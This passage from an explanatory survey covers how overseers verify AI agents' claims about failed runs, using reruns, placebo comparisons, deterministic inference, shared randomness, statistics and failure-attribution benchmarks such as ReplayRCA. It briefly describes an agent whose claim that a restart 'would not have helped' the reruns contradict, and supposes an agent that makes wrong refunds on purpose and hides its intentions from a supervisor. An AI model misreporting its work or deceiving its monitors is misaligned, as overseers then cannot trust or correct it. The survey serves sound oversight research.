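*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that temperature 0, even when it works as intended, fixes only the sampling rule and not the arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In double precision, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

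A model server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it divides up its sums differently depending on the batch. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the server as deterministic if the whole batch counts as its input. The result looks random to a single user, who doesn't control the rest of the batch. In the company's test, 1,000 repetitions of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts.

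Tiny differences in token scores can change a model's reply when two tokens are almost tied. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced one such case to step 280 of a reply, where a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token moved into first place. The two texts differed from that token on. The change was the smallest possible in that range in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. The model was processing only one request at the time, so a private server doesn't guarantee repeatable results. In this case the variation disappeared after the team switched off one component of the graphics card's software.

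Rounding also affects replies at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between identical runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. If every token in an agent's command had a probability close to 1, rounding is unlikely to have changed the command. An overseer who has the token probabilities from the original run can check this without rerunning anything.

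Restoring an agent can itself change the model's calculations. A server processes a prompt in large blocks but generates a reply one token at a time. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that a model groups its sums differently when it processes 100 tokens and generates 50 than when it processes all 150 as a prompt. In the original run, the lock-file agent generated its own messages in steps 1 to 11. After a restore, the server may process the whole history as a prompt, which makes the model's internal values slightly different even though the text is the same.

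*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested locally run agents at temperature 0. Repeating one complete series of 80 tasks reproduced every run exactly, but when the same task came up twice, the model's outputs matched in only 100 of 180 pairs. The study suggests that the output may depend on where in a series the model processes a prompt. An overseer who tested only complete repetitions would have judged the system deterministic, but a restored agent starts from a different point in the series, so its outputs may still vary.

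### Deterministic inference

Deterministic inference means serving a model so that the same request always gives the same result, whatever else the server is doing. One method is to rewrite the model's basic operations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used this method and got the same text in all 1,000 repetitions of a request, though one test task took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used serving program. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one but was about 34% slower on average.

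Xin and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns in the deterministic modes of two serving programs, which took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, but they used larger models on four graphics cards. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It keeps the fast operations but holds the choice between them constant, whereas servers otherwise base that choice on the batch. The developers made these measurements themselves and tuned Detent separately for each level of load.

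Another method is to keep the shape of the batch constant. Qi and colleagues give the protected request a fixed place in a batch of fixed size, so the length and content of the other requests don't affect its result. Their results don't carry over to a different batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) instead lets the server generate text in the usual fast way, then verifies it and goes back if it differs from the reproducible version. It does this extra work only for requests that need to be repeatable, which suits an overseer who runs a few checks on a busy server. *CoRun* (2026) reports that this method was slower than its own fixed-shape system when every request needed to be repeatable.

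For reruns to match, the whole server has to behave consistently. *Vosti* (2026) notes that operations whose results don't depend on batch size don't help if the server gives them different inputs, as when a cache sometimes reuses earlier results and sometimes recomputes them.

Checking claims with deterministic inference requires using it in the original run as well as in the reruns. If the original run used an ordinary server, deterministic reruns will match each other exactly but may not match the original. Most overseers also can't change how a provider runs its models, so they can use deterministic inference only for models whose weights they have.

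### When the model changes

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate, so the method compares averages from two periods. It then shuffles the replies between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled averages differ by at least as much.

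The test detected nine likely changes among 14 models at the provider Fireworks (2.2 per model per year) and 11 among 71 models at Chutes (0.8 per model per year). At one change a year, a model has about a 2% chance of changing within a week of the original run and almost a 40% chance within six months. The test also reacts to new server software or hardware, so a detected change doesn't necessarily affect how the agent behaves.

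Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per model at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used. But only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return the probabilities this monitoring requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a small change in the model shifts how often each appears.

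Over longer periods, the model may become unavailable or change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four hosted models in September 2025 and tried to test them again a year later. The providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old name but gave significantly different results. An overseer who wants to test what the same agent would have done should therefore run the test soon after the original run.

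A version change during the check is especially harmful if the overseer runs all the restarts first and then all the placebos. The new version would then affect only the placebos, and the difference would look like an effect of the restart. Running the two actions in random order spreads the change over both. The overseer can also send a short test prompt before and after the reruns, and start again if the replies have changed.

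### How often models repeat themselves

Measured repeatability depends on what researchers compare. Wording changes most often, but many of these changes are harmless. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose comparing only the properties that later steps use. If $\pi$ extracts those properties, two results $y$ and $y'$ count as equivalent when $\pi(y)=\pi(y')$. In the lock-file case, $\pi$ extracts the checker's verdict, so differently worded messages are equivalent if they lead to the same verdict.

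By this standard, single answers at temperature 0 are fairly stable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated 6,596 versions of mathematics questions and found that the share of answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse ranged from 1.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 2.3%. The changes went about equally in both directions, so the models' average accuracy stayed the same. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on the server, the answers to 33 of 1,319 questions (2.5%) changed. Qi and colleagues found that other requests in the batch changed 2 of 188 function calls, the structured commands that agents use to operate tools.

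Agents make many calls in a row, and an early difference can affect everything that follows. If each of the lock-file agent's 18 remaining calls has a 2 in 188 chance of changing, about 17% of continuations will contain at least one changed call. This figure is rough because the rate will differ between tasks, and not every changed call affects the outcome.

Measured rates for whole tasks are similar or higher. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents that build websites, compared agents with and without a simulated user who comments on failed attempts. The user appears only after the first attempt, so the study incidentally measured how often first attempts differ under identical conditions. Even at temperature 0, the first attempt succeeded in one run and failed in the other on 11.5% of 980 tasks for one coding model and 12.7% of 820 tasks for another.

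In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models each attempted 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit three times. In 30.6% of model-task pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The average success rate may not show this variation. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in about 59% of attempts, but Qwen3.7-Max succeeded all three times on 51% of tasks, compared with 43% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent's overall score hardly changed between runs, but 16 of the cases had mixed results.

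Runs can also fail for different reasons. *ARIA* (2026) had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 test the screens of a car's entertainment system. In 25 of 30 runs, the result matched the most common one for its task. The others mostly ran out of steps or hit a technical error before reaching a verdict, and no two completed runs of the same task reached conflicting verdicts. An overseer should therefore record why each continuation failed. If half of them failed because the agent software crashed, the result is weak evidence about the restart.

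### Shared randomness

When variation can't be removed, the overseer can at least give both actions the same luck. This is called shared randomness, and it works because the overseer is interested in a difference. Let $X$ be 1 if a rerun with the replacement action succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $Y$ be the same for a placebo rerun. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

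If the reruns are independent, the covariance is zero. With success rates of 0.5, each variance is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and the variance of the difference is 0.5. If shared randomness produces a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is $0.8\times0.25=0.2$, and the variance of the difference falls to $0.5-0.4=0.1$. The overseer then needs only a fifth as many pairs of reruns for the same precision.

Setting the same seed at the start of both reruns isn't enough, because an action that uses a random number shifts the numbers that later steps receive. Suppose the environment has one random-number generator, which produces 0.71 and then 0.12, and a simulated network that drops a connection if its number is below 0.2. After the deletion, the tests open a connection, the network draws 0.71, and the connection succeeds. After the restart, the service first uses 0.71 to choose a port, so the network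 draws 0.12 and drops the tests' connection.

The overseer can keep random numbers consistent between reruns by calculating each one from the seed, the number's purpose and a counter. The first test connection then receives the same number in both reruns, however many numbers the service has used. LMSYS does something similar for the model, using a hash function to compute the noise for token choices from a seed. *CoRun* ties the random-number generator to each request, so that other users' requests can't change its output.

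The model's choices also need a sampling method that turns the same noise into similar choices. Gumbel-max sampling, whose stability for single runs came up earlier, has this property. Farzaneh and colleagues write the choice of the $i$-th token as

$$A_i=\underset{v}{\arg\max}\,\{\log P_{i,v}+U_{i,v}\},$$

where $P_{i,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ and $U_{i,v}$ is its Gumbel noise, which stays the same in both reruns. The following example treats three possible next actions as if each were a single token.

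| Next action | Probability after deletion | Probability after restart | Noise | Sum after deletion | Sum after restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.31 | −0.72 |
| Read the log | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Reinstall packages | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.80 | −1.80 |

With this noise, the agent reads the log in both reruns. To find out how often the choices agree in general, let $p$ and $q$ be the two sets of probabilities. The chance that both reruns choose action $j$ is

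$$\frac{1}{\sum_i \max\left(\dfrac{p_i}{p_j},\dfrac{q_i}{q_j}\right)}.$$

The sum for the three actions is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.083, or about 78%. With independent noise, the agent would make the same choice only 40% of the time.

The agreement weakens as the reruns continue. If the agent writes a longer message in one of them, the noise for the fiftieth token applies to different points in the two texts. Starting a new series of noise at each step limits this, but the agent may already be doing different things in the two reruns. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to build matching pairs of runs for a web agent by removing the action it had chosen. They report that the pairs were no longer comparable after a single step. Shah likewise considers shared randomness difficult once the agents' contexts have diverged, and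 leaves it for later work.

A correlation of 0.8 is therefore optimistic for an agent with many steps to go, and impossible when the two success rates are far apart. If the replacement succeeds in 80% of reruns and the placebo in 50%, some pairs must end differently, so the correlation can't exceed 0.5. The variance of the difference then falls from 0.41 to 0.21 at best, which saves about half the reruns.

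Even a weak positive correlation between paired reruns helps. Some training methods for agents also rely on shared randomness. If a provider hosts the model, the overseer can still use the same random numbers for the environment in both reruns. The analysis must account for the pairing, for example by counting only pairs in which one rerun succeeded and the other failed.

### What the placebo removes

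With success rates in place of single verdicts, the effect of a replacement action from a given saved state is

$$\Delta=P(\text{success}\mid\text{replacement})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{placebo}).$$

This formula leaves out the original run because it may have failed through bad luck, such as one unlucky token or a brief network fault. Comparing it with the replacement would count the absence of that bad luck as a benefit of the restart. The placebo reruns and the reruns with the replacement are both subject to new chance events. They also share whatever else has changed since the original run, including a newer model version, a different server load and the altered arithmetic of a restored context. These changes cancel out unless they affect the two actions differently, as when the restart happens to repair a fault caused by the restore.

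Shah uses a different comparison, in which the agent chooses its action at the step again instead of repeating the original one. This answers another question. Suppose the restart always succeeds and the deletion succeeds in 20% of reruns. Suppose also that the agent, when it chooses again, restarts the service 40% of the time and otherwise deletes the file. New choices then succeed in

$$0.4\times1+0.6\times0.2=0.52$$

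of cases. The restart is 80 percentage points better than the deletion, but only 48 points better than letting the agent choose again. A claim that compares the restart with what the agent actually did needs the placebo. New choices are useful for finding out whether the agent usually makes this mistake.

### Five reruns of each action

In the lock-file case, suppose the overseer runs five continuations after each action. All five succeed after the restart, but only one succeeds after the deletion. The estimated effect is $1.0-0.2=0.8$, which contradicts the agent's claim that a restart "would not have helped". But with only five reruns per action, this estimate could be far off by chance.

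The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates. For $n$ reruns with an observed success rate $\hat p$, and with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For five successes out of five, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 1. For one out of five, it runs from 0.04 to 0.62. The simplest textbook formula would give the restart an interval from 1 to 1, wrongly implying that it always works. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, have the same weakness when every result is a success. Shah uses Wilson intervals for the success rates but a bootstrap for the difference, so the interval for the difference needs extra care when a small sample has a perfect score.

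The two Wilson intervals overlap slightly, but this doesn't show that the actions are equally good. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. It assumes that the action made no difference and asks how likely such an uneven split would then be. There were six successes in ten reruns, and they can fall on the ten reruns in 210 ways. In five of these, the restart has all five of its reruns among the successes and the deletion has one. The opposite result, with one success for the restart and five for the deletion, is just as uneven and also occurs in five ways. The two-sided $p$-value is therefore

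$$\frac{5+5}{210}\approx0.048.$$

This p-value is just below the usual limit of 0.05. One more success after the deletion would have raised it to 0.17. Combining the two Wilson intervals with Newcombe's standard method gives a range of about 19 to 96 percentage points for the effect. The restart probably helped, but the overseer can't say how much.

The $p$-value is valid only if the overseer decided on five reruns beforehand. Someone who adds reruns one at a time and stops as soon as the value drops below 0.05 will too often find an effect between identical actions. If the first five reruns are inconclusive, the overseer can choose a larger number of new reruns and judge the claim only by those.

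### How many reruns are enough

Smaller effects need many more reruns. Suppose the restart succeeds in 80% of continuations and the deletion in 50%, and the overseer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. With $p_1=0.8$, $p_2=0.5$ and their average $\bar p=0.65$, the usual approximation for the number of reruns per action is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx38.5.$$

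The overseer therefore needs about 39 reruns of each action, or about 45 with Fisher's test, which is more conservative. Five reruns of each would detect the difference only about 7% of the time. The same formula gives 10 reruns per action to distinguish 90% from 30%, and 388 to distinguish 60% from 50%. At the length and price assumed in the earlier cost estimate, 78 reruns would involve reading about 46 million tokens and cost about $46.

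Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. If all five continuations fail after the restart, the Wilson interval for the success rate after a restart still extends to 43%, so the result only weakly supports the claim that a restart would not have helped. The overseer would need 35 failures in a row to bring the upper end below 10%. Before the reruns, the overseer should decide how small an improvement would be too small to matter, then check afterward whether the interval for the effect excludes anything larger.

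The reruns also have to be independent. Ten continuations run at the same time on one overloaded machine may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

### Checking only failed runs

Overseers usually want to check runs that went wrong. But choosing runs because they failed also selects for bad luck, so some would succeed if rerun unchanged.

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and succeeds with probability 0.9 on 60 of them and 0.1 on the other 40. On average, 6 of the easier tasks and 36 of the harder ones fail. If the overseer reruns these 42 failed tasks without changing anything, about $6\times0.9+36\times0.1=9$ of them succeed. A replacement action that has no effect would therefore appear to repair 21% of the failures if the overseer compared it with the original runs. Placebo reruns would also succeed 21% of the time, so comparing the replacement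 with them would correctly give an estimated effect of zero.

The share can be much larger for capable agents, as the placebo reruns of Qwen 3.8 Flash showed. *AeroCopilotBench* shows the same problem in the steps that agents leave out. Depending on the model, agents carried out 44% to 89% of the required steps they had omitted in failed attempts when given another attempt at the same task. An overseer who inserts the missing step and sees the run succeed can't assume that the agent would have left it out again.

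The overseer could investigate only failures that repeat, for example by running three placebos for each failed run and keeping the run only if all three fail. This removes many unlucky runs but not all of them. If a run has a 30% chance of succeeding after the original action, all three placebos will fail 34% of the time. The overseer also needs to run new placebos after the selection to compare with the replacement, because it selected the run based on the first three failing. Reusing those three would put the placebo success rate at zero when it is really 30%, and a useless replacement would again seem to help.

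The bias reverses when an agent takes credit for a success. If the overseer selects runs that passed and replaces the action the agent credits, some reruns will fail because the first success was lucky. Here too, rerunning with the original action shows how many would have failed anyway.

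## Finding the action that made a run fail

When a run fails, the overseer usually wants to know which action caused the failure. A diagnosis such as "the agent failed because it refunded the wrong amount at step 40" implies that the run would have succeeded with a different action at step 40. The overseer can test this by rerunning with that action corrected. Canale and Soulis score models' diagnoses this way in *ReplayRCA*.

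### Sixty-two repeatable failures

The failures come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop. Agents have 15 tools for reading documents, tickets and orders, and for issuing refunds, cancelling orders, sending e-mails and correcting stock levels. An agent can choose the wrong action because it overlooked a single fact. For example, an agent compensating a customer for late deliveries may find an outdated policy next to the current one, another customer with the same name, a yearly limit on compensation, and a memo that moves the promised delivery dates because of a strike. At the hardest level, some facts appear only in images, such as a handwritten date on a delivery slip.

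Four small models made 787 first attempts at such tasks. Canale and Soulis kept a failed run as a candidate only if the agent failed the same task in at least two of three attempts. Five times for each candidate, they returned to the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, repeated it and let the agent continue. They discarded the run if more than one continuation succeeded. This left 62 of 78 candidates, with an average of 66 steps each.

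A diagnosing model is given the whole transcript of a failed run and told that it failed, but not why. The model proposes a single replacement action. Canale and Soulis run five continuations after that action and five placebo reruns at the same step. They call the difference between the two success rates *causal repair*, which estimates the effect $\Delta$ defined earlier.

### Thirteen models without a clear winner

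Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models. Its replacements raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3 points. None of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benchmark is too small to show whether the models are equally good. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably separating two models that are 10 points apart would take about 84 failures.

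The settings also affected the scores. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points when it could reason longer. The other Claude models also ran below their highest setting, so Claude Fable 5.1's twelfth place is weak evidence of what it can do.

An overseer with one failed run should not rely on a single diagnosis. Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all the failures twice. Its average score changed little, from 37.1 to 33.5 points, but it chose the same step in only 74% of the failures. The measured repair for a given failure changed by 21 points on average, though some of that change comes from having only five continuations per action. If the overseer tests several diagnoses and picks the one with the best result, luck will make that diagnosis look better than it is, so the overseer needs new reruns to confirm it.

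The placebo can change which model's diagnoses score higher. The agents succeeded in 47.7% of continuations after Claude Fable 5.1's replacements and 45.5% after those of Claude Opus 5.5. But the agents' own actions also led to success in 11.6% of continuations at the steps Fable chose, compared with 2.6% at the steps Opus chose. Subtracting these placebo rates gives Opus the higher causal repair, 42.9 points against 36.1.

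Canale and Soulis also restarted each failure from a randomly chosen step and repeated the agent's own action there. The agents succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, compared with 3.5% of the reruns used to select the failures. The selection probably favoured runs that were unlucky in those reruns, since a run with a true success rate of 30% has a 53% chance of succeeding at most once in five. Restarting from a random step probably also helped, because that step often comes before the agent has overlooked an important fact and so gives it another chance to find it. By the time of its first refund or e-mail, the agent may already have based its plan on the wrong facts.

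At the steps Grok 4.7 chose, repeating the agent's own action (the placebo) led to success in only 4.5% of continuations. We would expect this if Grok usually chose the step with the mistake, because the placebo would then repeat the mistake.

### What one action can repair

The 13 models repaired some kinds of failure much more easily than others. In 12 runs, the checker found a missing refund and a missing or incomplete e-mail, and the average repair was 73.5 points. In another 13 runs, it found at least three different kinds of error, and the average was 13.4 points. This supports Canale and Soulis's suggestion that some failures combine several mistakes, so one action can't fix them.

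A replacement can help without containing the right answer. Replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped raised the success rate by 41.1 points on average, compared with 46.5 for those that redid the faulty operation. In 17 of the 33 failures at the level with images, the agent had never opened an image. The average gain in these cases was 50.2 points, against 27.6 when the agent had looked at the images and still failed. The two diagnosing models that couldn't process images did about as well as the others at this level, since a model doesn't need to see an attachment's contents to recognize that the agent should open it.

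A successful repair shows an overseer that the model found a useful place to intervene, but not that the model could have completed the task or that its written explanation of the failure was correct.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

An overseer may also want to stop a failure while the agent is still working. Canale and Soulis tested this with the same failures. A supervising model follows a recorded run and is shown each irreversible action before it happens. It can allow the action or replace it, but can make only one replacement per run. It isn't told how the run ends, and the 62 failures are mixed with 25 successful runs. Each intervention carries a 5-point penalty, to discourage needless ones.

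Each of the five supervising models intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but in only one to eight of the 25 successful ones. They are unlikely to have done this by recognising the agents' styles, even though Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the successful runs and none of the failures. If they had, they should have intervened more often in weaker agents' successful runs than in Qwen's. In an enlarged set of successful runs, they intervened in 5 of 59 by weaker agents and 16 of 90 by Qwen.

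Four models diagnosed the 62 failed runs afterwards and also supervised them live. The table gives the average change in success rate in percentage points, excluding the cost of intervening.

| Model | Diagnosis after the run | Intervention during the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
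| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference was significant, and it remained significant after correction for the four comparisons ($p=0.010$). Sol was among the best models at explaining failures but the weakest of the five at preventing them.

Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read something. In failing runs, 81% of its interventions were of this kind, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervising models. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later named in its own diagnosis. An agent can still make the same mistake after reading the right document, whereas a correction at the mistaken action replaces that action.

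The restriction to irreversible actions doesn't explain Sol's result, because 90% of its later diagnoses named such an action. Unlike a model diagnosing the run afterward, a live supervisor doesn't know that the run will fail and hasn't seen the remaining steps. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed to Sol's lower score. Only one of the four models had a large difference between the two tasks. That is enough to show that an overseer shouldn't choose a live supervisor by its explanations alone, but not how often models are much better at explaining failures than at supervising live runs.

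*ReplayRCA* is a preprint, and all its results come from one simulated environment. The failing agents were small models, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. Stronger agents may fail in ways that are harder to repair.

The agents' mistakes were also unintentional. If an agent issued a wrong refund on purpose, replacing that refund might not help, because the agent could issue another one at the next step. The repair would then fail even though the diagnosis was correct. An agent hiding its intentions could also give a supervisor fewer signs that anything was wrong.

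### Labels and points of no return

Most benchmarks for diagnosing failures compare the step a model names with a label, usually from a human annotator, without rerunning anything. Canale and Soulis estimated how this would change their ranking by using the step that most of the other models chose as the label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this consensus in 87% of failures and would have ranked first, but it was eighth by causal repair. Grok 4.7 would have ranked third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43.

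This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the ranking by causal repair is so unstable that even a perfect label would not have reproduced it exactly. When Canale and Soulis split the failures into random halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.47, or about 0.62 when adjusted to the full number of failures.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers in $\tau$-bench, a benchmark that judges success by the final state of a database. They used the following procedure to find the decisive step of a failed run.

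1. Apply the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to obtain the target state.
2. For each point in the failed run, take the database as the agent left it and check whether the correct actions can still produce the target state.
3. Find the agent's earliest change to the database after which they no longer can.

Only 66 of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model, had a confirmed decisive step. In the others, the agent had left something undone and could still have reached the goal when it stopped. The label for these runs marks the point where the agent gave up, which by definition comes near the end. Always picking the last step was therefore correct in 67% to 96% of runs on three sets made up mostly of such failures. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, which was typically near the middle, this rule did little better than chance.

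The share varies widely, so 11% is not a general figure. For the same agent, it was 36% with airline customers and 2% with shop customers, and for GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecom tasks it was 87%. The share depends on how often an agent does something it can't undo rather than stopping too early.

Naagarajan and Streif also differ from *ReplayRCA* in that they never let the agent continue, so their decisive step is one after which no agent, however capable, could reach the goal. A run without such a step can still contain an action worth replacing. If an agent declares a task finished without sending a required e-mail, the goal is still reachable, and sending the e-mail instead of that final action may be enough. In *ReplayRCA*, the diagnosing models chose the last step 117 times, and the agents then succeeded in 90% of continuations. But this worked because the models chose the last step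 when it suited the failure. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol choose it every time, its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

### Failures that recover without a diagnosis

Luan and colleagues measured how often failed runs recover without a diagnosis. They restarted 536 failed web tasks from the beginning, up to three times each, and 6.90% succeeded at least once. This is much lower than the 27.7% in *ReplayRCA*'s reruns from random steps, even though they allowed three attempts and didn't exclude failures that recovered easily, both of which should have raised their figure.

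The main reason is probably the difficulty of the tasks, since an agent can recover by luck only on a task it can sometimes do. In the study by Luan and colleagues, the agents succeeded in only 64 of their 600 original runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced most of the failures in *ReplayRCA*, succeeded in 43% to 100% of its first attempts, depending on the type and level of task. Luan and colleagues also ran their model at temperature 0, while the agents in OpsWorld ran at 0.7 and so varied more between attempts.

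Restarting from the beginning instead of partway through is a less likely explanation. Luan and colleagues also tried single restarts from a random step, which repaired 3.73% of the failures. But those reruns let the system choose its action again at that step, while *ReplayRCA* repeated the original action, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

General advice didn't significantly change the recovery rate compared with restarting without advice. Agents recovered from 4.29% of the failures within three attempts when they first reflected on their failed answer, and from 3.73% when a separate model criticised the answer.

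Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. An overseer therefore can't assume that a low recovery rate means stable results. It also can't take the rate from another study, because the rate depends on the agent and the task.

### When later steps change too

A diagnosis from a transcript gives the overseer a particular action to test. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, can search for the responsible step without such a diagnosis. It returns to each step in turn, lets the agent choose again and measures how the probability of failure changes. The difficulty is that the agent also repeats all its later choices, and may choose differently.

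In a constructed example, an agent looks up an order, decides to give a refund that the rules forbid, and sends a confirmation. If it made the decision again, it would give the refund 60% of the time, so choosing again at that step lowers the probability of failure from 100% to 60%. Choosing again at the confirmation changes nothing. But choosing again at the lookup also lowers the probability to 60%, because the agent then makes a new decision about the refund too. The lookup and the decision both appear to have an effect of 40 percentage points, although the lookup had nothing to do with the failure.

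Shah solves this with the *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, that step is the decision about the refund, after which the run fails whatever the agent does. *ReplayRCA* has less need for such a rule because the agent makes its later choices again after both the replacement and the placebo.

The rule selects the agent's last chance to avoid the failure, which may not be where it first went wrong. Suppose the agent checks its work after giving the refund and has a 50% chance of noticing and reversing the error. If it fails to notice, the rule selects the check instead of the decision to give the refund. The selected step also depends on the number of reruns, since detecting a small effect at a late step may require more reruns.

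Letting the agent choose again can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. If the agent in the example always gave the refund, its probability of failure would stay at 100% no matter which step it was rerun from. Repeatable failures are often the ones an overseer most wants to understand, and finding their cause requires forcing a different action. Shah's tool can also do this, as well as change a tool's output, edit the agent's context or switch to another model.

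### Sharing the blame between two errors

Some runs fail only because two errors occur together. For example, an agent may misread an amount and then skip the check that would have caught the mistake. Correcting either error would have prevented the failure, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible.

Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a result among those who jointly produced it. Let $S$ be a set of steps at which the agent repeats its original actions, and let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when it chooses again at all the others. For two steps, the Shapley value of step 1 is

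$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

This is the effect of keeping the original action at step 1, averaged over two cases: one where the agent chooses again at step 2, and one where it repeats its original action there.

Suppose the agent makes each error 30% of the time when it chooses again, independently of the other. The run fails only if both errors occur, so $v(\varnothing)=0.3\times0.3=0.09$. If the agent repeats one error, the probability of failure is 0.3, and if it repeats both, it is 1. Each step then has the value

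$$\tfrac12(0.3-0.09)+\tfrac12(1-0.3)=0.455,$$

and the two values add up to 0.91, which is exactly the difference between the original failure and a run in which the agent chooses again at both steps. Testing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the misreading, because the agent also gets another chance at the check, and 0.70 for the skipped check. Together these make 1.61, well over the total.

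These probabilities reproduce the case Shah used to validate the method. The tool estimated values of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about zero for a third step that had no influence. Both this case and the three-step run on which Shah tested the point-of-commitment rule were artificial models with known probabilities. The tests therefore show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not that the method finds the right steps in long runs by real agents.

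If either error is enough to make the run fail, and each still has a 30% chance of occurring, the probability of failure is 0.51 when the agent chooses again at both steps and 1 when it repeats either error. Each error then has a Shapley value of 0.245. Correcting the earlier error alone saves the run only if the agent avoids the later one in the rerun.

Computing Shapley values exactly takes too many reruns to be practical, because a run of 30 steps has more than a billion possible sets $S$. Shah's tool therefore adds the steps in random sequences and averages each step's effect. Even one sequence involves 31 sets, so with five continuations for each set, it requires 155 reruns. Some sets may also produce runs that make little sense. For example, if the agent chooses again at step 1 and looks up a different order, repeating its original refund at step 2 may refund an order that it hasn't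 looked at.

### What other methods rerun

Several other methods test a diagnosis by changing a step, but they differ in what happens after the change.

*AgenTracer* (2025) replaces an agent's action with guidance from an oracle, a source that knows the right action, and replays the run to find the decisive step. It also creates failures by inserting faults. It uses these methods to produce more than 2,000 labelled failures and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. The model predicts the decisive step from the log of a new failure, but an overseer would still have to test that prediction.

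Inserted faults can also make poor training material. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from another benchmark, each with one inserted error. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time found the error in every run. Models trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. The models had partly learned to look for where the agent's reasoning stopped, a by-product of how the benchmark's developers had inserted the errors. Xu and Gao didn't test *AgenTracer*, so it is unclear whether its model has the same weakness.

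*CausalFlow* tries up to three corrections for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. It reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. But it executes corrected runs only for programming tasks and relies on a language model's predictions for the rest, including web questions and medical browsing. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks, about 91% and 86% were correct.

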